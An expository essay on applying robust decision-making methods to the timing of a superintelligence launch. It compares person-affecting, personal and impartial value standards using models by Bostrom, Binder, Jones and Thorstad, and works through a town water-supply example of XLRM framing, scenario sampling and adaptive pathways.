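# Can robust decision methods find AI policies that hold up under conflicting values?

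## The question and the ideas it rests on

Robust decision methods are ways to choose a policy when nobody can confidently predict the future. With older methods, an analyst looks for the policy that does best in the most likely future, or best on average. With a robust method, the analyst tries each policy in many possible futures, looks for the ones where it fails, and prefers a policy that does acceptably in nearly all of them. Planners have used these methods mostly for water supply, coasts and climate. Decisions about advanced AI seem like a natural next use, but people who argue about AI disagree about what matters as well as about what will happen. Some care most about their own survival, some about everyone now alive, and some about the whole of the future.

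A developer that could launch a superintelligent system, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, can launch now, wait while engineers make the system safer, or run tests and decide based on the results. Launching it might bring cures for most diseases, perhaps even for aging, but it might also kill everyone. A working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), includes a model of the testing option. The developer starts by treating 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent as equally likely values for the chance of catastrophe, so the average is 50 percent. A system with risk *r* fails a test with probability *r*. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, Bayes's rule then gives an average risk of about 20 percent after one pass and about 80 percent after one failure.

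Even if the system passes and everyone agrees on 20 percent, the test result doesn't help them decide whether that is low enough to launch.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime whom faster medical progress might have saved. Two people could accept the same numbers for the ten-year delay and still make opposite decisions, because they count different lives. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 620 million over ten years (somewhat fewer than Barnett's total). Cutting the extinction risk by one point would avert 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Someone who counts only people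 alive today will therefore probably refuse the delay, at least on this crude tally, which assumes that a successful launch would have saved all 620 million. Someone who also counts people who might live later will accept it, because Barnett cites an estimate that the future could hold more than 10²³ human lives, and one percentage point of that is more than 10²¹.

On the one-year trade they agree. The delay costs 62 million lives and averts 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, so even the person who ignores later generations says yes. People with very different values can therefore sometimes support the same policy, and a method that found such policies systematically would be worth having. (Barnett's actual position rests on a forecast too. He thinks the probability of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Real quarrels about AI usually mix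 the two kinds of disagreement.)

### Deep uncertainty

Decision analysts call situations like this deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) gave a definition that later work in the field repeats, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the American research institute RAND. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models describe how actions lead to results, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results.

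Short definitions of deep uncertainty often mention only models and probabilities and leave out the clause about values. A reader could then conclude that deep uncertainty is just ignorance about the world, which more research might remove. RAND's introductory web page, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the clause, and so does *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018), a paper written to interest philosophers in the field. The clause seems hard to do without for AI, because the two people above would still disagree even if the developer learned the exact risk of its system.

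In the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, a decision maker lists the available actions *a* and the possible states of the world *s*, gives each state a probability *p*(*s*) and each result a utility *u*(*a*, *s*), and chooses the action with the largest expected utility, Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*). Lempert and colleagues grant that this is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where the theory's assumptions hold. But Helgeson points out that the theory assumes beliefs and preferences rich enough to fix one probability distribution and one utility function. Two people with different utility functions have different sums to maximize, so they may choose different actions without either making a mistake.

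Averaging the two utility functions requires a weight for each, and the parties disagree about the weights. Averaging also works poorly when the scales are this far apart. If the person who counts future lives gets a weight of one in a million, the single percentage point still contributes 10¹⁵ lives to the sum, against 620 million on the other side, so the person who counts only the living has no influence on the result. Rescaling the utilities can reverse that, but then whoever picks the scale determines the result.

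People's values also influence their forecasts. Lempert and colleagues expect rival parties to choose whatever probabilities support the position they already hold, which is easy to do when the data fit a wide range of futures. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that expert advice built on predictions can undermine trust in these conditions. Expected utility remains a good guide for one person with settled values and decent probabilities, but it is a poor way to resolve disputes between parties who disagree about either.

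### Three standards of value

The personal standard judges a policy by one's own expected length and quality of life. Health economists often combine the two in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as a fraction. Bostrom compares a person facing the launch decision to a heart patient who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. The standard gives different people different answers, since the old and the sick have little time to wait while the young and comfortable have more to lose. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, argues that actors who value mainly their own survival will accept more launch risk than is best for humanity. Strictly applied, the standard excludes concern for others, so a grandmother who would accept a delay for her grandchild's sake is no longer using it.

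The humanity standard judges choices by the welfare of all people now alive, adding up everyone's personal stake and counting each person equally. Most of Bostrom's paper takes this view, which he calls "person-affecting". Philosophers use that term for theories on which we care about "making lives good but not about making good lives", in the words of the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism. Counting people equally is a choice, and Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst off, which changes the best launch date.

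"Humanity's welfare" can mean the welfare of people alive today, or it can also include that of later generations. A child born halfway through a ten-year pause counts only in the wider sense. Binder uses the wider sense and scores a launch date by the probability that humanity survives to realize its potential. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects that many living people care about future generations, and that an analysis of existing people's own well-being leaves this concern out. From here on, "the humanity standard" counts only people now alive unless otherwise noted.

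The impartial standard is the value of the whole future, counting everyone who may ever exist equally. Bostrom calls this the impersonal perspective, and in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) it led him to put the safety of technological development ahead of its pace. He had planned to analyze launch timing from this perspective too, but he writes in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the work "might never get done". People who accept the impartial standard can still disagree about whom "everyone" includes, and so about whether human extinction caused by AI would leave the future without value. Barnett argues that AI systems that destroyed humanity might go on to build a civilization of their own, and he sees no good reason to assume that it would lack moral value.

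Some objections to a launch fit none of the three standards. Haggstrom holds that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This requirement concerns who decides, and a policy could score well on all three standards while violating it.

### Policies, futures, models and outcome measures

Robust methods depend on separating things that people mix together in ordinary argument. Lempert and colleagues sort these into the levers decision makers can pull, the uncertainties outside their control, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures people use to rank the results.

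A policy is a course of action that a decision maker can adopt. It may be a single act, such as launching on a given date, or a rule that ties the act to later events, such as "launch after three passes in a row, and after any failure go back to work". Bostrom concludes that once informative tests exist, the developer should choose among rules of this kind, because a developer who commits to a fixed date cannot respond to bad news.

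A future is one complete set of assumptions about the uncertain factors. For example, in one future the system's true chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, safety work halves it every two years, and a rival developer is eight months behind. If the rival is three years behind instead, that is a different future. An analyst can test a policy in a future without assigning that future a probability. Many authors call this a "scenario", but Lempert and colleagues use that word only for a future combined with a policy.

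The model is a set of relationships, usually written as a computer program, that calculates the outcome of a policy in a given future. The analyst uses each run to answer one what-if question, and nobody has to believe the output as a prediction. Where experts disagree about the relationships, the analyst can run several rival models and treat the choice of model as one of the uncertain assumptions that define a future.

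An outcome measure is a number used to judge a model run, and values enter through the choice of measure. An analyst could use a single run of a launch model to compute the remaining life expectancy of a particular 70-year-old, the total life-years of everyone now alive, or the probability that civilization lasts another thousand years. Lempert and colleagues used four measures in their demonstration on sustainable development over the twenty-first century, including a development index for the world's rich North alone and a worldwide index that gave weight to the environment.

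### The best policy and the robust policy

A small example shows how the best policy may differ from a robust one. The scores below are invented and run from 0 (disaster) to 100. The average weights the three futures by their forecast probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent, in the order shown.

| Policy | Sound system, no rival near | Hidden flaw that tests would reveal | Sound system, rival close behind | Average | Lowest score |
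|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Wait for test results | 75 | 70 | 55 | 72.5 | 55 |

If the forecast is right, launching now is the best policy by a wide margin. It stays best until the probability of a hidden flaw rises to about 30 percent, assuming the other two futures keep their relative proportions. With an acceptability threshold of 50, below which a party counts a policy as having failed, launching fails in the future with the flaw. Waiting passes in all three futures, so it is the robust policy, even though it beats launching in only one of them. But if the forecast is right, waiting scores 17.5 points lower on average than launching. Its robustness also depends on the threshold, because at 60 waiting fails in the future where a rival is close behind.

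The table's single outcome measure reflects one set of values. An 85-year-old with a failing heart might score the same policies by his own prospects. He might give waiting a 30 in every future, since he will probably die before the launch, and give launching 90, 5 and 85 in the three futures. At a threshold of 50, he would find waiting unacceptable in every future. Neither policy would then be acceptable under both sets of values in all three futures. An analyst would look for another policy that is, perhaps a few months of intensive testing, but might not find one.

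Lempert and colleagues meant robustness to cover this case. They define a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well, compared to the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and under "the many value systems held by different parties to the decision". They concede that a strategy rarely gives good results in every plausible future by every relevant value system, so somebody has to judge which values and futures should weigh more, and that judgment is partly moral and political. They promise only that the decision makers will know which futures and values their choice has treated as unimportant. They also don't think robustness suits everybody. People who are badly off now may count a missed chance as the real failure, and the 85-year-old is plainly one of them.

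### Where the methods came from

Statisticians proposed judging a policy by something other than its average result before computers made this practical. In the 1940s Abraham Wald studied what later writers call the maximin rule, which selects the policy whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst result is 55 for waiting and 10 for launching, so the rule selects waiting. Around 1950 Leonard Savage proposed using regret, which is how far a policy's result falls short of the best result available in the same future. The largest regret is 60 points for launching and 35 for waiting, so minimizing the largest regret also selects waiting. Savage knew the rule had faults, as Lempert and colleagues recount. When a group uses it, a view counts the same however many people hold it, and members can influence the outcome by lying about the weights they give to different futures.

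In 1972, Jonathan Rosenhead and other British operational researchers connected robustness with flexibility, on the grounds that a good first step leaves many good later steps open. At RAND in the 1990s, Steven Bankes proposed running a model many times to explore the consequences of different assumptions, and James Dewar and others helped the US Army find the assumptions on which its plans depended. The 2003 book combined these ideas into robust decision making. The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory separately and set it out in a 2001 book. The theory measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a policy misses a stated requirement. Ben-Haim also included an opportunity function for decision makers who hope the estimate is wrong in their favor.

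## How far the three standards disagree about AI risk

A simple measure of the disagreement is the longest delay a person should accept to reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Under the assumptions in Bostrom's papers, that delay is about five months for someone who counts only people now alive, and more than ten million years for someone who counts the whole future. A few changes to those assumptions remove most of the difference.

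### What people now alive stand to gain

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without it. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

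(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

which means when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. Better lives raise both limits. If a year after the launch is worth two years now, they become 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

But a developer facing a 50 percent risk today might face 20 percent in ten years, so Bostrom also models the timing. Before the launch, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 per year, and after a successful launch at a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400. The risk of a failed launch starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a steady rate *r* as safety work proceeds. A launch at time *t* then gives each person an expected

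*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

years of life. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the developer should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

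If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold for launching is 18.6 percent. A developer who starts at 50 percent should wait 9.4 years to reach it, and one who starts at 5 percent should launch at once. If safety work removes half the risk each year, waiting is more useful and the threshold drops to 3.4 percent, but a developer who starts at 50 percent reaches it in under four years. If it removes only 1 percent a year, the threshold is 69 percent, and a developer at 50 percent has no reason to wait. Long delays therefore make sense mainly when the risk is very high and safety work is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

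Bostrom then adds other things people care about. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 14.3 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 75.8 years |
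| Life after launch is twice as good | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 27.1 years |
| Mild aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting favors delay because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, while a death next year still counts almost in full. A better life after the launch favors haste, but once the benefit is large enough, the best date depends mainly on the chance of living to receive it, and making the benefit a thousand times larger changes little. Risk aversion favors delay because a cautious person values the next ten years of life more than the last ten of 1,400. Together, these factors shift the best date by a few years if safety progress is fairly quick, but discounting alone shifts it by six decades if progress is slow.

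The model probably overstates the harm of delay. Its constant death rate of one in 40 a year implies about 200 million deaths among today's eight billion people in the first year, but the real number is about 62 million. Most people die old, while a constant rate spreads deaths evenly over all ages. With the real death rate in the formula and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the acceptable risk for a launch today falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent.

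The death rate also affects how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to each person's expected life, which is 1 percent of 1,400. When the risk is low, a year's delay shortens expected life by about 34 years in Bostrom's model, so the reduction is worth five months of delay. At the real death rate, a year's delay shortens expected life by about ten years, so the same reduction is worth about 17 months.

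Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest just after a developer has a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that capability quickly and then pause.

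He also warns that a badly made pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. Work may move to less careful countries, or into military programs if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A pause meant to be brief may also never end. He sees the least danger when the leading developer spends its own lead on precautions, because that pause stops when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, much shorter than most of the delays in the table.

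### The old, the sick and the young

The best launch date for the average person is wrong for many people. Suppose the risk from launching AI now is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Under Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is still 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk reaches 13 percent, but by then the person with ten years left would most likely be dead.

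Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable lose less if a launch fails and gain more if it succeeds, so giving extra weight to the worst off moves the best launch date earlier. He also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favor the young and therefore a later launch. He rejects this view, arguing that old age seems to offer little mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

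If other medical research slowed aging, the old could wait longer too. In the scenario with uneven safety progress, a death rate of 1/1,400 before the launch would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years when the risk starts at 80 percent. If ordinary research on aging works, policies that speed it up would therefore reduce the conflict between age groups.

### What the whole future is worth

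The classic argument for delay is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a civilization that spread through them could support enormous numbers of people for most of that time. Extinction would lose that entire future, while a delay would lose only the years before the spread began. If the future would last a billion years at a roughly constant value, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of that, or ten million years. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk, meaning the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential, by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

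That figure assumes that delay adds no danger of its own. Binder's timing model drops this assumption, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague might destroy humanity before the launch. The model also assumes that a successful superintelligence would end such threats. The chance of a good future is then the chance that humanity survives until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting helps as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the chance of survival falls. If the risk of a failed launch shrinks at a steady rate *r* per year and the background risk of extinction is λ per year, the developer should launch once the risk of failure has fallen to λ/(λ + *r*).

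Binder's threshold is Bostrom's with λ in place of *m*₀ and with *m*₁ set to zero. Someone who counts the living looks at how fast people die, while someone who counts the whole future looks at how fast humanity might die out. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent, Binder's threshold is about 1 percent and Bostrom's is 18.6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the wait is about 38 years under Binder's threshold and about 9 under Bostrom's.

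The background risk also shortens the delay that a gain in safety can justify. At 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point, so a one-point gain in safety justifies a delay of up to ten years rather than ten million. Barnett's ten-year delay for one point had looked clearly justified to someone who counts later generations, but now its harm and benefit are about equal. Estimates of the background risk are guesses, however, and at 0.001 percent a year the longest justified delay rises to a thousand years.

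A modest concern for the future also narrows the gap, because life expectancy in Bostrom's model changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who gave up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy could wait almost 20 years to launch, when the risk would be about 6 percent.

### Jones on tolerable risk and justified spending

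In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year it runs. People should stop it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster, with a standard risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of the logarithm's 1, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, they should stop at a total risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start the AI in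 any of these cases.

The size of the population and the weight on later years cancel out of this rule, since everyone who would enjoy the extra wealth would also lose by extinction. People who count different generations could therefore agree on the answer, while different attitudes to risk could change it by a factor of eight even among people who count the same generations. Jones finds that the tolerable risk becomes much larger if AI also lengthens lives. His comparison leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system, on which the standards diverge most. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends the model to include safety progress during a pause and economic growth without AI, both of which reduce the losses from stopping.

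In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI as given and asks what safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers: the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, the risk itself, and the value of a remaining life in years of consumption. With his cautious guesses, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

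Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, which spending could halve. Even if future generations are given no weight, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, although in a third of them the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. When he also gives weight to future people equal in number to the present population, the best amount rises to 29.5 percent in the main case and 18.4 percent on average. Jones told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

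So a selfish person and a mildly altruistic one both want far more safety spending than there is now. Jones credits a similar point to Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no weight on future generations, already justifies large sums. Their argument makes agreement likely on any measure whose main cost is money, though a strict impartialist would keep spending long after the benefits to living people had run out. If the future counts a million times as much as the remaining lives of people alive today, the best amount under Jones's equation is more than 98 percent of GDP. The argument also gives weaker support to long delays, whose main harm is that people die waiting.

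### Objections to counting only the living

Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's decision to restrict the question to existing people. He calls the restriction a "deniability clause", since readers will come away with a case for developing AI quickly, and Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one perspective. Haggstrom also doubts that living people want what the model maximizes. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that few would accept even 1 percent. He cites no survey, but Bostrom does assume that people value extra centuries of life very highly. In 2013 Bostrom had published a calculation that pointed the other way, estimating that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Haggstrom didn't want politicians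 to take that literally either.

In reply to similar complaints online, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as his overall view. He thinks it may be one part of a sounder view, and that governments care much more about their current citizens than about the distant future. He also writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. That seems a fair defense of the mathematics, but the paper's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" reads a lot like a recommendation.

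Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent risk of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about later generations should prefer it to the first, because the 240 million survivors could have descendants.

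Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure only marks where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. His later models add risk aversion and other considerations. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same, and that the lottery leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. The critic replied that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, with a 50 percent starting risk and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the developer in the basic timing model still launches at a 32 percent risk. Bostrom's moral distinction may well be right, but his formula doesn't reflect it, so an analyst who wanted to respect it would have to add it as a separate requirement.

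### Whether the gap is as wide as it looks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that stopping serves both the living and the future. This follows if they are right about the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, if the starting risk is 99 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of it a year, people now alive should wait 35 years before launching. If safety work makes no progress, they should never launch. But these results depend heavily on the risk being nearly certain. At 95 percent with no progress, launching still gives each person 70 expected years, compared with 40 without it, so someone who cared only about life expectancy would launch. Discounting later years by 3 percent makes not launching the better choice.

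Other authors dispute what the impartial standard implies. If Barnett is right that AI systems could build a valuable civilization after destroying humanity, a takeover loses less than everything. Suppose their civilization would be worth 90 percent as much as ours. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is then worth a million years of danger-free delay. But with Binder's background risk of 0.1 percent a year, and if those other disasters would leave no successors, the same reduction is worth only one year of delay, which is about what it is worth to people now alive. Barnett's argument therefore makes a large difference only when combined with background risk. It also depends on a judgment about the inner lives and goals of future AI systems that nobody can check yet.

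Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what was possible, perhaps because of a single serious moral mistake. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of survival and, if it survives, will achieve 20 percent of its potential on average. Raising the 20 percent to 22 would do as much good as raising the chance of survival to 99 percent. An impartialist who accepts this has to consider how a delay would affect politics as well as safety. A pause that led to worldwide tyranny, one of the dangers on Bostrom's list, could fail the impartial standard even if it lowered the risk of extinction.

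In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the stakes are astronomical. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each century carries an extinction risk of *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *f* · *v*, so removing all of it adds only one century's worth of value, because later risks remain. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 · *v*/*r*. That is five years' worth of civilization if the risk is 20 percent per century, and a thousand years' worth if it is 0.1 percent. People who think the dangers are high and lasting should therefore put a lower value on reducing them, which is a problem for those who cite high risk as the reason to care.

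The result changes if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" and the risk will soon fall to almost nothing. Surviving this century would then secure a very long future, and the astronomical figures would apply again. Bostrom and Binder both expect a successful superintelligence to provide much of that protection. Anyone who agrees has a strong impartial reason to get the launch right, even if that means a long wait. The case for asking living people to wait is much weaker if new dangers are expected to keep appearing after a successful launch.

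## Robust decision making, step by step

In robust decision making (RDM), the analyst starts with the policies that the people in the last section are already arguing about. The analyst finds out where each policy fails, then asks whether the parties can accept one of the policies even if they still disagree about the odds of catastrophe or whose lives count.

In an invented example, a town uses all 10 million liters of water that its wells yield each day. It will need more over the next 25 years, so the council is considering a dam on the local river and a desalination plant on the coast. Pensioners worry about their water bills, and market gardeners worry about running short in a dry year.

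### Framing the decision

The analyst first meets the council and both groups, then sorts what they tell her into four lists. Practitioners call the lists an XLRM table, after the letter they use for each.

| List | In the town | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain factors (X) | Fall in dry-year river flow: 0 to 50 percent. Extra water needed: 2 to 8 million liters a day. Electricity price: 10 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour | Scientists and engineers propose the ranges; either group can ask for wider ones |
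| Policy levers (L) | Build the dam or build the plant | The council |
| Relationships (R) | The dam yields 8 million liters a day, minus the fall in river flow, for $3 million a year. The plant yields 7 million in any weather, for $5 million to $9 million a year depending on the electricity price | The analyst, who writes the model |
| Outcome measures (M) | Shortage in a dry year; yearly cost | The gardeners and the pensioners |

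Each group also sets an acceptability threshold. The gardeners want no shortage in a dry year, and the pensioners want the new supply to cost no more than $8 million a year. The analyst shouldn't choose these thresholds, because they depend on what the groups care about.

At the midpoint of every range, the river falls by 25 percent and the town needs 5 million extra liters. The dam then yields 6 million liters and is much cheaper than the other option, so an analyst who planned for the most likely future would recommend it.

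### Sampling the futures

Trying ten values of each factor in every combination would take 1,000 runs of the town's model. With thirty factors, even two values of each would take more than a billion. Latin hypercube sampling covers the ranges with far fewer runs. To get five futures, the analyst cuts each factor's range into five equal slices and takes one value from each slice. She then shuffles each factor's values and combines them, so that each slice appears in exactly one future. She would normally pick a random point within each slice, but the table uses the midpoints.

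| Fall in river flow | Extra water needed (million liters a day) | Electricity price | Dam | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 | 20 cents | passes | runs short |
| 15% | 3.8 | 28 cents | passes | costs too much |
| 25% | 6.2 | 12 cents | runs short | passes |
| 35% | 2.6 | 24 cents | passes | passes |
| 45% | 5.0 | 16 cents | runs short | passes |

Each policy passes in three of the five futures, but five are too few to separate the policies. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) reports that real studies use anywhere from a few hundred futures to several million. With 1,000 futures in the town's model, the dam passes both tests in about 67 percent of them and the plant in about 62.5 percent. The computer produces a database with one row for each policy in each future. At this stage, nobody has said how likely any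 of those futures is.

### Finding the failures and revising the policies

The analyst next looks for what the failures have in common. The dam always runs short when the river has fallen by more than a quarter and the town needs more than 6 million extra liters, a rule that accounts for half of its failures. She can find such rules by eye when there are a few factors, but with thirty she needs the statistical search described in the next section.

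To address these failures, the council could build the dam now and reserve a site on the coast. It would add a smaller plant of 4 million liters a day only if the town's spare water in a dry year falls below 2 million liters a day. Reserving the site brings the yearly cost to $3.5 million, and adding the plant brings it to between $6 million and $9 million. The analyst runs this new policy through the same 1,000 futures.

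| Policy | Enough water | Cost within limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Large plant | 83% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Dam now, small plant if needed | 100% | 78% | 78% |

The new policy beats the large plant on both measures. But the pensioners might still prefer the dam, which never exceeds their limit. The analyst shows both groups the trade-off, and they suggest changes. One is to repair leaky pipes, which would save 1 million liters a day for $500,000 a year. The town would then add the small plant in half of the futures instead of two thirds, but the repairs would push more of those futures over the cost limit. The share passing both tests would fall to 75 percent, so the council drops the idea.

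The gardeners then offer to pay any yearly cost above $8 million. They would have to pay in 22 percent of the futures, and never more than $1 million a year. With that change, the policy meets both groups' requirements in all 1,000 futures. The two groups still value water and money differently, but they now have a policy that both can accept. (Nobody can make a similar payment to a person who dies while waiting for superintelligence.)

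Under the agreement, the council may spend more than it needs to. In the middle future, the dam alone would be enough, for $3 million a year. But the town's spare water is only 1 million liters a day, so the council adds the small plant anyway and pays $7.5 million. The extra spending makes no difference under the pensioners' threshold, because any cost up to $8 million is equally acceptable. The pensioners may want to lower the threshold once they see the numbers, and the analyst would then return to the framing step.

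### Searching for policies by computer

The council came up with the first two policies, but people may overlook good combinations when there are many levers. In 2013 Kasprzyk and colleagues added a computer search to the procedure and called the result many-objective robust decision making. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random policies, runs them through the model, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them to make new ones. After many rounds it returns a set of policies for which improving one outcome would worsen another. Applying the same test to the shares in the table eliminates the large plant, because the dam with the optional small plant beats it on both measures. The dam alone stays in because no other policy does as well on cost.

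People choose from the set after seeing what they would give up for each gain, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how many dollars a shortage is worth. *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives* (2015) explains that if the outcomes are merged into one score before the search, a few concerns can determine the design in ways that nobody intended or can predict. This risk is probably the best reason to use the many-objective version when people's values conflict.

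But Kasprzyk's version searches in a single reference future, so the policies it finds may do badly in others. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared it with two later versions on a standard test problem, in which a town chooses how much pollution to release into a lake that could become permanently polluted. One repeats the search in four more futures where the first policies did badly. The other searches for robust policies directly by scoring every policy over 50 futures during the search.

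They then tested all the policies in the same 10,000 futures and removed any policy if another was at least as robust on every outcome and more robust on at least one. When the town had to fix its releases for every year in advance, 1 of the 90 policies from the single-future search remained, along with 25 of the 291 from the five-future search and all 7 from the direct search for robustness. But the direct search took 15 million evaluations of the lake model, compared with 2.5 million for the five-future search and 500,000 for the single-future search. Its policies also tended to do worse in individual futures. Letting the town adjust its releases over time made the policies more robust but didn't reduce this loss of performance. Bartholomew and Kwakkel consider the five-future search a practical compromise.

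### Adaptive policies and pathways

The plan to add a small plant if spare water runs low is an adaptive policy. The council watches a signpost, here the spare water in a dry year, and acts when it falls to a trigger, here 2 million liters a day. The trigger has to leave enough time to build the plant. If conditions change steadily, spare water shrinks by at most about half a million liters a day each year, so a margin of 2 million is just enough for a plant that takes four years to build. A sudden drought or a new factory could use up that margin sooner.

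*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) extended this idea to long sequences of actions. An action reaches its tipping point when changing conditions stop it from meeting its objectives, and the date when this happens is its "sell-by date". The date differs between futures, so the analyst estimates it across many of them. A rough estimate is enough, such as 50 years on average, with a range of 40 to 60.

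Planners then draw the possible sequences as a kind of subway map, with 100 years running from left to right. In one of Haasnoot and colleagues' examples, the current policy is a line that ends after four years, when it begins to miss its targets. Planners can then change to any of four other lines. Lines A and D reach the right edge of the map. Line B ends after about five years, and planners have to change again. Line C reaches the edge in most futures, but in one unfavorable scenario they have to leave it for another line. The map contains nine routes that all meet the minimum standard, and a scorecard beside it compares their costs and side effects.

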